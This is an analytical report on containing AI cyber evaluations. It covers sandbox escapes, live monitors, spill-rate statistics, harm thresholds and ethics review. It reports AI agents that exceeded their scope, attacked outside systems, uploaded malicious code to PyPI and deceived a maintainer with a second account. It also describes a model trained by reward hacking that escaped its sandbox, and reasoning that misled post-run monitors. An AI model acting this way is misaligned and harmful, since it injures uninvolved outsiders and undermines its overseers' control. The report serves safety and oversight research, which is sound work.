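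In a more demanding check, the model under test reads the sandbox's configuration before the evaluation, looks for weaknesses, and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People watch closely, there is no internet connection, and ideally the exercise takes place inside a second sandbox. The second sandbox makes the exercise responsible, since the model may not stop when told. Anthropic recommends probing at length because an evaluation may consist of thousands of runs, and each gives an agent another chance to find a flaw.

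Failing to find a way out of a sandbox is still weak evidence that it is secure. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown vulnerability, and a model that finds nothing in a week of probing may find something the next week. Misconfigurations also seem to be common. When Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found several that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox. Anthropic says that until the summer it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

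Containment also means limiting what an agent can learn from inside the sandbox. In an experiment that AISI published in April 2026, a sandboxed agent worked out AISI's name, inferred who its human operator was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. Such a leak is a problem for staff, and it could also distort the test results, because an agent may behave differently if it knows who is testing it.

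Evaluators must also make sure the task can be done, because many of the agents that caused spills were stuck. Anthropic asks evaluators to confirm that a challenge is solvable in principle. AISI checks that it is solvable *by the intended route*. AISI's standard is better because a task that an agent can finish only by corrupting someone else's software is also solvable in principle.

Both checks take place before the run, so neither is complete. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the target worked at first but shut down after 24 hours. An evaluator should keep checking that the target is up, and end the run automatically when it isn't. Even then, some tasks will be solvable but too hard for the model, and the agent may not be able to tell these from broken ones. Giving the agent a way to quit without penalty helps in both cases.

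Fictional names also need checking. Irregular now favours rechecking them against real domains before each run, because people register new domains all the time. Anthropic's list doesn't include this check, which is odd given that a shared name led Opus 4.7 to a real company. Checking for exact matches won't catch everything. Irregular reports that one model strayed to a site whose name only resembled the fictional company's and found publicly posted credentials there.

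An evaluator could avoid some of this trouble by registering the fictional company's domain itself, which costs a few pounds a year. It could also use an ending such as ".example" or ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can own an address under it. But a reserved ending reveals to the model that the company is fictional, so buying the domain is better if the company should look real.

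### Telling the model where to stop

AISI's agents had no instruction to leave real people alone, and the prompts in Anthropic's incidents listed no permitted targets. Anthropic now asks evaluators to state the targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt. It wants these limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access".

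Telling a model that it can't reach the internet is a statement of fact, and it becomes false as soon as somebody misconfigures the network. The model then has a reason to treat real websites as simulated. An instruction not to go online applies whether or not the connection is open, and it also makes the result easier to interpret. A model that goes online after a plain instruction not to has disobeyed, whereas if it was falsely assured that it couldn't, investigators have to work out what it believed. That took Anthropic several weeks and left a good deal unresolved.

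### Monitors that can end a run

According to Irregular, the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Evaluators do so many runs that even a rate that low can make an incident likely. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000 and the runs were independent, an evaluator would have a 39% chance of at least one incident in 5,000 runs and an 86% chance in 20,000. Before the summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. A reviewer who reads a tenth of the transcripts has a 90% chance of missing a single bad run.

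Anthropic wants a monitor on every run to track the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. The monitor can be another model or a set of fixed rules, and it is configured with the scope of the exercise. If the agent leaves that scope, the monitor alerts a human and ends the run.

Inside the company, Anthropic uses a stricter safeguard, a classifier that looks for aggressive probing, escape attempts and unexpected internet access, and blocks the action before it happens. This is much better for people outside the test than ending the run afterwards, when the first file may already be gone. AISI likewise describes its new monitoring as able to flag or block actions as they happen. There seems to be no good reason for outside evaluators to have the weaker version, since all four of Anthropic's incidents took place in their environments.

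One reason may be false alarms, since a monitor that stopped every attack would stop every test. False alarms are easier to avoid when a test has no internet access, because any traffic to an outside address is a violation and a simple rule can catch it without judging the agent's intent. When a test has internet access, the monitor has to distinguish a permitted download from an attack on a third party. These tests most need a good monitor, but it is also hardest to build one for them.

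When Anthropic tested its new live monitors against the incidents, they caught the behaviour reliably, but this result deserves some caution because Anthropic built them after it knew what had gone wrong. The filters that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents that Anthropic had analysed in depth. Monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 case because they were misled by the reasoning's references to a simulation. An evaluator that follows Anthropic's advice and lets the monitor read the model's thinking should therefore have a separate rule for network traffic that applies whatever the model's reasoning says.

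### Where the three sets of requirements differ

ASD wrote its guidance mainly for senior leaders, such as the heads of security who authorise a test. The guidance applies when agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and when testers have weakened the model's safeguards.

| | Anthropic | AISI | *Securing AI testing environments* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should follow it | Outside testers of unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic itself | AISI's own staff | Any organisation doing higher-risk tests of AI cyber abilities |
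| Network access | None by default, except to the model | Staff must justify it, under fine-grained controls | Model how agents could misuse it, and limit permissions |
| Before the test | Verify isolation, let the model probe the sandbox, confirm the task is solvable | Check that the task is solvable by the intended route | Test the emergency shutdown |
| During the test | A monitor alerts a human and ends the run | A monitor flags or blocks actions out of scope | Operators can isolate systems or stop the test |
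| Reliance on the model | Write the scope as instructions, alongside other controls | Containment should not depend on the model's choices | Do not rely solely on prompts or built-in safeguards |

Anthropic's list is the most specific, and an evaluator could use it as a checklist, but it has no equivalent of ASD's shutdown test. A monitor that ends a run is of limited use if nobody has tried stopping hundreds of runs at once. The person who has to stop them may still be learning how while an agent is inside a third party's database. In July, AISI needed up to an hour to stop everything, which was quick by that summer's standards but still a long time for anyone under attack.

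ASD also recommends short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. The agents in AISI's test copied material for one another to a public page. If an agent does this with a password, the password keeps working after the run ends unless it expires or operators revoke it.

The three also differ in what happens to someone who ignores them. Anthropic can withhold its unreleased models from an evaluator that won't commit to its practices, and says it resumed external cyber evaluations with them in place. ASD offers advice. AISI paused its highest-risk tests, worked with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the changes and then decided it was ready to resume most of its work. Anthropic's leverage covers only tests of its own models. When it published the list, it was still writing companion practices for partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards for work other than evaluations,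 although an agent's attack can do the same harm under either kind of contract.

### Why the model's good conduct is not containment

In October, AISI (2026) stated that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. This is a matter of caution, but it also follows from the purpose of testing a new model, which is partly to find out what it will do. If containment works only when the model behaves safely, the evaluator has assumed part of what the test is meant to find out.

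AISI's replay of its incident shows how unsafe that assumption is. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put Mythos 5 into simulated versions of the original evaluation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks.

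This last result is worse than what Anthropic found in its replays of the PyPI case, where bluntly stating that the machine was live kept Mythos 5 from repeating its original upload. The same model heeded a warning in one setting and ignored a comparable one in another. An evaluator can't know in advance whether a warning in its own prompt will work, so a well-written scope is worth having but provides very little protection on its own.

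Using a different model would not remove the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, although Mythos 5 stood out. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, an auditor provoked the models and the only solution lay outside the stated scope. The rate of severe harm was about 80% for Mythos 5 and about 30% for two newer models, so even the newer models often crossed limits they had been told about.

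That drop may not mean that the problem will fade as models improve. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models do better because of improved training or because they are aware that someone is evaluating them. If awareness explains most of the improvement, the improvement could vanish in the case that matters, when a model recognizes that it is on the real internet.

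Newer models do not always behave better. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In OpenAI's own test, Astra never went after the tempting targets. Both results can be correct because the two tests offered different temptations, but an evaluator who had read only OpenAI's result would have been quite wrong about how much containment Astra needed.

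Outside evaluators also know little about how a model was trained. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises, all taken from its real training environments, that let the model earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. Anthropic's released models did not do this to the same degree. In a spring review, the company had flagged over 10% of the environments then in use for faults, including ones that allowed this kind of cheating. An evaluator who receives a finished model can't see how many such exercises were used to train it.

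### What a test loses without the internet

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet, so tests without it are less realistic. This is a serious objection to the default of no access. If an offline test understates what a model can do, the developer may release it with safeguards that are too weak, and any harm will again fall on outsiders. Rossow and colleagues, malware researchers who wanted better containment, also recommended giving malware internet access because experiments without it were less realistic.

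But evaluators who open a connection to learn what a model can really do may also make the test less accurate and its score harder to interpret. Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti, in *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems* (2012), pointed out that a malware sample's behaviour depends on outside machines whose state the researcher doesn't control, so nobody can repeat the analysis under the same conditions. AISI had this problem in July, when later agents picked up accounts that earlier ones had left online and so faced an easier task. Kimi K3 found a benchmark's answers on GitHub, so its score measured its skill at searching.

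Graziano and colleagues wanted to remove the dependence on outside machines. Their system recorded the network traffic between a piece of malware and those machines, learned the pattern and then replied in the machines' place. An AI evaluator can do something similar with local copies of software packages, documentation and public lists of known flaws. When an agent requests a page that has no local copy, the request is logged, and someone decides whether to add one before the next run. Malware analysts likewise block traffic, read the records and make exceptions, but they make an exception by allowing a connection rather than adding a file.

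Copies have limits, because an agent tries a wider range of actions than a botnet does. A recorded website can't open an account or answer a message that nobody has sent before. For that, the evaluator needs a simulated service, which a language model can run. In some of Anthropic's tests, another model made up the result of every action the agent took, so the agent had no real system to damage. But made-up results may be wrong. A simulated server might report that an attack succeeded when it would fail on real software. These simulations are therefore better for studying conduct, such as whether a model will deceive someone to finish a task, than for measuring skill. To measure skill, an evaluator should run the actual software on its own machines.

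Simulations have already worked fairly well for studying how models behave. In AISI's replay, Mythos 5 again attacked people it had no authorisation to attack, and no real maintainer had to read its code. The open internet wasn't needed to reveal this behaviour, at least in that model. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model may behave well because it has recognised the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, and it means that misbehaviour in a simulated test is stronger evidence about a model than good behaviour is.

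If a research question requires a human opponent, an evaluator can use a network whose owner has agreed to the test, as in the ARTEMIS study. The evaluator should still route the agent's traffic so that it can reach only the machines the owner has approved. Otherwise, other people's systems are protected only if the agent follows its list of permitted targets.

Evaluators still won't be able to find out some things safely, such as how well an agent deceives a stranger who suspects nothing. But they need that knowledge less often than the realism objection implies. If a model's offline score is already high enough to require the strongest safeguards, a higher score with internet access wouldn't change them. If the score is low, evaluators can report it as a lower bound, say what the agent lacked, and try a richer copy of the internet before asking for access to the real one.

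The larger obstacle is probably time. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation that involves thousands of simulations. That is too little time to build a convincing copy of a code-hosting site or to let a model probe a sandbox "at length". Developers who require evaluators to contain tests properly will have to give them the model earlier, or pay for shared test environments that evaluators can maintain between releases.

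## How much risk to outsiders is acceptable

Even a well-contained test carries some risk, so evaluators have to decide in advance how much they will accept. They need separate harm thresholds for starting a test, stopping it and reporting what happened.

### Starting, stopping and reporting

Before a test runs, the evaluator estimates how likely it is to affect outsiders and how badly, and doesn't begin if the estimated risk exceeds the start threshold. Anthropic asks its outside evaluators for a sealed network, a solvable task and a written scope, which together amount to a start threshold without a numerical limit.

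The stop threshold applies to what people or monitors see while the test is running. It should require much less evidence, because stopping by mistake wastes some computing time, while a stranger may lose their data if the test wrongly continues. Anthropic began reviewing its old transcripts on 23 July and found some that day in which Claude might have reached the internet. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and identified the first three incidents the next day. OpenAI, by contrast, had resumed its evaluations in early July after its agents caused an outage.

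A stopped test should have to meet the threshold for starting again before it resumes. Anthropic did something like this with the environments where it trains unreleased models. It paused the riskier environments for several weeks and kept some closed until a person could review them.

The report threshold applies to what has already happened, and it shouldn't depend on proof of harm, because the evaluator sees only its own side. If an agent entered someone's system or wrote to them under a false name, the evaluator should tell them, even if it believes no harm resulted. If a website blocked a crude probe, the evaluator could include it in a published tally instead. Some incidents also have separate legal reporting thresholds. On 4 August, OpenAI said it would review the stop conditions and notification procedures in its third-party testing, which suggests the existing ones were too vague.

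### Minimal risk and the unknown outsider

Rules for human-subjects research already include a threshold called minimal risk. Under the Common Rule, a study poses minimal risk if the probability and magnitude of the expected harm are no greater than those people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. Taking a small blood sample from a healthy adult usually qualifies, but giving them an untested drug does not.

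In research generally, whether a study exceeds minimal risk mostly determines which protections it needs, such as whether a board can waive consent. A riskier study can still go ahead if the board approves it and the subjects agree. The outsiders in a cyber evaluation have no chance to agree, so their position is closer to that of children in a study that offers them no direct benefit. US rules ordinarily limit the risk in such studies to minimal, or slightly above minimal if the study could yield vital knowledge about the child's own condition. A parent normally has to give permission as well. Nobody can give permission for an unknown outsider, which is a reason to want a limit at least as strict for cyber evaluations.

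The standard considers the risk to each person, which is a problem when a test could harm any one of many people. Suppose a test has a 26% chance of breaking into one website, and ten million poorly defended sites are equally likely to be the victim. Each owner then faces a risk of about 1 in 40 million, which is tiny compared with the ordinary risks of running a website. The risk to every owner is therefore minimal, even though the evaluator has a 26% chance of breaking into somebody's site. Worse, the standard makes a test appear safer when the agent could reach more strangers.

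Medical researchers can also screen their subjects. If a drug is dangerous for people with heart disease, they exclude those people, and the risk to everyone else may be acceptable. An evaluator can't exclude a small clinic that has no backups, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance that the agent will find it.

Setting the threshold for the test as a whole therefore makes more sense. The evaluator should ask how likely the test is to harm anyone, and how badly it could hurt the most fragile outsider the agent might plausibly reach.

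### From one run to a whole test

If each run independently spills with probability p, all n runs stay clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one spill is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Irregular says that testing a model before release typically takes at least thousands of runs, so 3,000 is a modest number. Estimates for a test of that size differ widely depending on which published figure is used.

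| Source of the rate | Spills per run | Chance of at least one spill in 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review (6 runs in 141,006) | 1 in 23,501 | 12% |
| The ceiling that Irregular reports | 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
| AISI's test (10 runs in 122) | About 1 in 12 | Nearly 100% |

At AISI's rate, a spill becomes more likely than not after nine runs. To keep the chance of a spill below 1% over 3,000 runs, an evaluator needs a rate below about 1 in 300,000 per run.

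Showing that a rate is this low takes many runs. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of n clean runs in a row would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 29,956 runs. So an evaluator needs about 30,000 clean runs to claim, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one run spills, the evaluator needs about 47,000 runs in total. To claim a rate below 1 in 300,000, it needs about 900,000 clean runs.

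Even thousands of clean runs can leave a substantial risk to outsiders. After 3,000 runs without a spill into outside systems, an evaluator can claim with 95% confidence only that the spill rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the next 3,000 runs would have a 95% chance of at least one spill.

Collecting the evidence is also an ethical problem, because counting spills on the open internet exposes outsiders to the risk being measured. An evaluator could instead count them inside a second sandbox, where an agent that escapes the first finds only decoys. Past a certain point, though, the case for safety has to rest on how the containment works, because nobody will do 900,000 runs before each test.

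### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but they aren't. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's first review attacked the same company in the same scenario. Counting three incidents instead of six runs lowers the estimate for 3,000 runs from 12% to 6%. Agents also build on one another's work. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token in AISI's test that an agent running another developer's model had left in public.

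When spills are not independent across runs, fewer tests may have any, but those that do may have many. Suppose that one test in 100 has an open connection by mistake, and that one run in 100 spills when the connection is open. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000 per run. But a test of 3,000 runs has about a 1% chance of any spill, compared with 26% if the runs were independent, and a test with an open connection has about 30 spills.

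This is a good reason to stop all runs after the first spill, not just the one that spilled. In the example, the first spill shows that the connection is open, so the expected rate for the remaining runs rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

Evaluators also miss spills. If Anthropic's first search had found only half of them, the 12% would become about 23%. If a monitor catches half of all spills and flags none in 30,000 runs, evaluators can conclude only that the rate is below 1 in 5,000. Anthropic (2026) later scanned 481 million transcripts with an automated screen and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This process found all four known incidents again. That's encouraging, but a process that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew about these four.

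The settings behind the three rates also differ. Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet in all 141,006 of its runs. If only a tenth of them had a working connection, the rate among those runs was ten times higher, and 3,000 runs like them would have a 72% chance of a spill. All of AISI's agents had a connection. Red Sky Alliance, a threat-intelligence organisation, reports that AISI calls its figure a count, not a rate. This caution is sensible because the figure pools seven models that behaved very differently.

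The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit the formula. OpenAI had prompted its models to pursue advanced exploitation along complex attack paths, and about 700 agents joined the attack. An evaluator could count the attack as one spill or as one spill per agent.

The biggest weakness is that a new model may do what earlier ones did not. Five of the models in AISI's test had no spills, but they had only 44 runs between them. Even if all five shared a single rate, 44 clean runs can't rule out a spill rate of about 1 in 15. The attack on Hugging Face is a more worrying example. According to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, earlier OpenAI models had met the same sandbox obstacle as the models that attacked Hugging Face, and given up. An evaluator could have recorded thousands of clean runs with the earlier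 models and learned almost nothing about the later ones.

### Grading the harm

A spill rate also treats every spill as equally bad. In one of the 19 actions AISI counted, GPT-5.6 Sol used a public tunnelling service to put a server containing attack code on the internet. The set-up didn't work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it. At the other extreme, Mythos 5 sent emails with malicious content to both maintainers of the open-source project, according to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison.

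METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) grades incidents on two scales: overreach, or how far an agent knowingly went beyond its scope, and deception, or what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. They range from agents that stay within the bounds of the task to those that resist an active human investigation or an attempt to shut them down. Within a tier, a model scores overreach by how hard the same feat would be for a human, and deception by how hard the deception would be to discover reliably.

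METR catalogued 44 incidents, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. These findings are useful to someone worried about an agent escaping its developer's control.

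Neither scale measures harm to outsiders, so both are less useful to the owner of a small website. Scoring by difficulty may even rank such harm backwards, because a badly defended site is easy to break into and its owner may have the most trouble recovering. When Opus 4.7 read strangers' chats and deleted an account, it used basic techniques and, according to Anthropic, did not try to conceal what it had done. That incident would probably score low on both scales. METR's catalogue also covers only agents that deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so a harmful accident might not appear in it.

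IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists seven warning signs that people are losing control of AI systems. They include deception, manipulation and unauthorised resource acquisition, in which an AI system obtains access or tools it was not supposed to have. The report's scale starts at Level 0, where nobody has observed any of the signs.

- At Level 1, they appear only in research or controlled evaluations.
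- Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign.
- Level 3 covers consistent patterns across real incidents, or two or more signs in the same system.
- Level 4 includes widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.
- At Level 5, control has fundamentally failed and the harm is large-scale.

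IST placed the incidents of summer 2026 at Level 2, because they had moved from tests into real systems and shared one sign, unauthorised resource acquisition. That rating is hard to reconcile with IST's scale. IST found three signs in AISI's most serious case, which is enough for Level 3 and matches part of the description of Level 4. The agent had also concealed what it was doing. IST may have been assessing the general state of AI rather than that one case, but then evaluators can't use a scale of this kind to judge how serious a particular incident is.

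IST's scale includes harm only near the top and doesn't distinguish between one deleted account and a hospital that can't open its patient records. IST seems aware of this gap, since the first open question in its commentary on the incidents is who else was affected.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades events by harm, but on a national scale. The lowest category, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but fall short of the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. The next covers great damage that is difficult to contain, and the highest covers damage that is both maximally severe and permanent. Every known spill of 2026 would almost certainly count as a deviation, and so would a spill that bankrupted a small company.

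An evaluator needs a scale that starts much lower, at the loss of an hour of a volunteer's time. The evaluator should record both what a spill did and what it could plausibly have done, since luck often makes the difference. Red Sky Alliance notes that the reviewer had a chance to catch the malicious code only because GitHub doesn't run automatic checks on a newcomer's proposed code until a maintainer approves them. AISI assessed each of the 19 actions for its potential to cause harm.

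### Combining severity and likelihood

The following table shows how an evaluator might turn both into a decision. The probabilities are for the whole test, and the cut-offs are examples, not established limits.

| Possible harm to an outsider | Chance below 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | Above 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance: time lost, but no access gained | Start with automatic monitoring | Start with a person watching | Redesign the test |
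| Intrusion: private data read, or code run without permission | Start with a person watching | Ask outside reviewers | Do not start |
| Lasting damage: data destroyed or a business halted | Ask outside reviewers | Do not start | Do not start |
| Danger to life or essential services | Do not start if the agent has any known route out | Do not start | Do not start |

For each row, the evaluator estimates the chance of harm at least as bad as the row describes, then follows the strictest answer any row gives. For example, a test might have 3,000 runs in which the agent has an open internet connection and no safeguards. At Anthropic's rate, the test has a 12% chance of a spill, and all six runs that rate is based on got into somebody's system. That puts the test in the right-hand column of the intrusion row, so it should not start.

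To move it one column to the left, the evaluator would need a rate below about 1 in 300,000 per run. The evaluator can't demonstrate a rate that low by counting, so it would have to close the connection or replace the open internet with local copies.

The table is for deciding whether to start a test. Once an agent has made unauthorised contact with an outsider, the evaluator should stop the test, regardless of the original estimate. Whether the incident meets the threshold for reporting depends only on what happened.

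### The objection from false precision

One reasonable objection is that these numbers are too unreliable to support such a table. Even if Anthropic's runs were independent, with only six events the 95% confidence interval for a 3,000-run test is about 5% to 24%. Severity is even harder to estimate because it depends on whom the agent happens to find. An evaluator that wants a low rate can also get one by adding thousands of sealed, harmless runs to the total, and a board that sees "0.8%" may forget to ask how it was calculated.

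The last point seems right to me as a warning about how people use numbers, but it isn't a reason to do without them.

The uncertainty matters only when it could change the decision. For a test with an open connection, estimates range from about 5% to near certainty. All are above 1%, so an evaluator who doubts the 12% figure still has no reason to start the test.

Numerical estimates are much less helpful when their range crosses a cut-off. An evaluator might put the risk of a sealed test anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50, depending on how likely it thinks the sandbox is to have an undiscovered flaw. It should report the whole range and act on the upper end, because outsiders could be harmed if it chose a lower figure and was wrong. If that rules out too many useful tests, improving the sandbox is a better use of the evaluator's time than refining the estimate.

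Evaluators who avoid numbers still make judgements about risk, but those judgements are harder for others to check. AISI, for example, was still relying on a judgement about internet access that it had made for weaker models. A written estimate that named the models it covered might still have been wrong, but someone would have had to review it when AISI began testing a new model.

### Limits that don't depend on an estimate

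The table is poorly suited to judging deception. A maintainer who reads an agent's lies and rejects its code has lost perhaps an hour, which is a nuisance on the table's scale. But in AISI's test, after someone warned publicly that the agent's code was malware, the agent used a second account to vouch for the code. It planned to post that comment a few minutes after its own denial so that the two would look independent. Willison reproduces this sequence from AISI's technical report. If people have a right not to be deceived this way, a low damage score doesn't make the deception acceptable.

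One answer is an absolute limit that forbids deceiving real people who haven't agreed to take part, however unlikely or slight the damage. Such a limit is easy to understand and doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the risk. It also leaves less room for argument when a developer wants results within three days and evaluators are tempted to conclude that the risk is just low enough.

No test can guarantee that an agent won't deceive a stranger, because any sandbox might have an unknown flaw. A rule against any chance of deception would therefore forbid every test. Allowing a small chance per run doesn't solve this, because the risk adds up over many runs. If the rule allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance per run, a test with 3,000 runs could comply and still have a 26% chance of deceiving at least one person.

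The limit works better as a rule about what evaluators do. They should never knowingly give an agent without safeguards a way to send messages to people who haven't agreed to receive them. Evaluators can check before a test begins whether they have followed this rule. If an agent gets out through a flaw that careful checks missed, that is an accident, and the evaluators must stop the test, but they haven't broken the rule. AISI's test would have failed this check because its agents could reach anyone on the internet.

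An absolute limit on risk to outsiders might block a test whose benefits would far outweigh the harm of one lie to one maintainer. Such cases should be rare, because simulated people, or volunteers who don't know when they will be approached, are fairly close substitutes for strangers.

There is a good case for making two other limits absolute. The first is a ban on letting an agent publish harmful code where anyone might install it, as Mythos 5 did on PyPI, because the evaluator then can't put an upper bound on the damage. The second is a ban on testing with any known route to systems that keep people alive.

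A longer list of absolute rules would probably do more harm than good. For example, a ban on all contact with outside systems would forbid downloading an ordinary software package. Evaluators who have to make exceptions to one absolute rule may start making them to the others. The rule against deception also needs a definition, since an agent that registers an account with a throwaway email address may not deceive any person. A workable test is whether the agent could send something that a real person is meant to read and believe.

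Limits on conduct also cover cases that a list of targets misses. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but it had no rules for how the agents could use the open internet. Nobody had listed the maintainer's project as out of scope, because nobody had expected an agent to go there.

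## Who should review a test before it runs

Limits on risk protect outsiders only if someone applies them before the test starts. At present, that person usually works for the organisation that wants the results. In medicine, a committee with no part in the study does this review, but cyber evaluations seldom go before one, largely because of how US law defines the committee's job.

### Why ethics boards rarely see these tests

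Suppose a US laboratory tests an unreleased model on a simulated company network. An IRB has authority over the test under the Common Rule only if it is research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. The laboratory could argue that it is only checking a product, although that is harder to maintain if it publishes the results. The test must also involve human subjects, which a simulated network does not have, and a federal agency must normally conduct or support the work. The Food and Drug Administration imposes similar rules on private drug trials, but no US regulator does so for private cyber evaluations.

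Removing the funding condition would change little. Maryland requires all research on human subjects in the state to follow the federal rules, whoever pays for it. A laboratory in Baltimore could still repeat AISI's July test without going to an IRB, because no human subjects would appear in its plan. Even if an IRB did review the test, the regulation requires it to weigh "risks to subjects" against the expected benefits, which leaves out risks to outsiders, such as a maintainer whom nobody is studying.

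Timing is also a problem. If an agent writes to a maintainer during a run, the maintainer has arguably become a human subject. By then the board has already reviewed a plan that involved no people and decided that it wasn't human-subjects research, much as the University of Minnesota's board did with the hypocrite commits study.

A study shared between two organisations can run without review by an outside ethics board, even if each organisation has a defensible reading of the rules. This happened in 2012, when Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds for one week to find out whether emotions spread between people online. Researchers at Cornell University helped to design the study and analyse the results, but Cornell's IRB decided that it had nothing to review because Facebook had collected the data itself. The journal that published the study later expressed concern about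 it, but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. Facebook afterwards built its own internal review process, which shows that a technology company can do so without a legal requirement.

The Common Rule does not apply to AISI. British law requires independent ethics review for drug trials and some other medical research. For most other research, universities, funders and employers decide what to review.

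### What developers and evaluators do instead

AISI candidly listed the reasons for its incident but did not mention an ethics review before the test. Irregular did not mention one in its account either. Both organisations have since strengthened their internal checks. Irregular is setting up a team to challenge the company's own assumptions about security, containment and control of the models. AISI has worked on how it makes decisions about risk during evaluations.

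These changes are worthwhile, and an internal team will understand the test far better than a university ethics board. But its members work for an organisation that has promised someone a result. Anthropic's arrangement has the same weakness, because when an evaluator wants more network access than the default allows, the evaluator and Anthropic decide together, and both want the evaluation to go ahead.

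OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders on whether a model's safeguards are good enough under the Preparedness Framework. The group relies on cyber evaluations for evidence of what a model could do once people are using it. Deciding whether an evaluation is itself safe to run is a different task.

Under the Australian guidance in *Securing AI testing environments*, one senior leader would answer for a test. That is better than having nobody answer for it, but a security chief's ordinary job is to protect their own organisation. Irregular points out that most security systems likewise protect an organisation from attackers, and that few can protect other people from an automated attacker inside it.

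Two sets of standards for evaluators might have filled the gap. One is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, written by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The "third party" in the title is the evaluator. The clauses quoted in a critique of the standard, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), cover whether the developer controls the evaluator and whether the evaluator's staff also work for the developer. These clauses protect the findings from the developer's influence, but an evaluator could comply with all of them and still attack a server belonging to someone who has no part in the test.

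The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, mentions third parties only as owners of data. The signatories want evaluators inside AI companies to have the same access as highly privileged employees, with exceptions for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties. They also want these evaluators to assess the companies' operational and safeguard practices, which could easily include how a company tests its models. An embedded evaluator might therefore be a good person to review a test, provided that it isn't the evaluator's own.

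The other document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together the AI institutes of ten governments and blocs, including AISI. It came out in July, the month AISI's test reached real people. It excludes evaluations of agents and adversarial testing of safeguards, and refers readers elsewhere for advice on configuring sandboxes. It recommends turning off internet access where a test doesn't need it, but as a way to stop models from looking up the answers. Under its guidance, evaluators who switch off safeguards should record this and justify it by the objective of the evaluation, which they can do honestly without considering anyone outside the test.

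The network's glossary describes preregistration as best practice, and defines it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments before the evaluator starts to onboard the model. Evaluators who follow this practice already have a point at which someone can reject a test, so adding a question about outsiders would take little extra work. The network may soon have a chance to add one, because its members plan to work next on other common problems, with particular attention to agents, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

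### Existing models of review

Other fields have tried several ways of reviewing risky research. These differ most in when reviewers see the research and what they can do about it.

| Review | Who decides | When | Power | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRB | At least five people, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution | Before the study, and again during riskier ones | Refuse, set conditions, suspend | Often weeks for a full board |
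| USENIX Security | The conference's reviewers | After the experiment, when a paper arrives | Reject the paper | Months |
| Tor Research Safety Board | Volunteers who study Tor | Before the study, if researchers ask | Advice only | Depends on the volunteers |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Faculty from several disciplines | Before researchers receive their grant | Hold back the money | Follows the grant calendar |
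| US review of risky pathogen research, 2017 rules | A federal panel | Before funding, if the agency refers the project | Advise the agency to refuse or set conditions | Can take months |

USENIX Security now expects every paper to discuss its ethics, which is stricter than its earlier rule about human subjects. Its reviewers probably understand network attacks better than anyone on an IRB. But they see the work only after it is finished, when rejecting the paper can't undo the test's effects, such as an email that a maintainer has already read. Rejection can only discourage later researchers who want to publish there.

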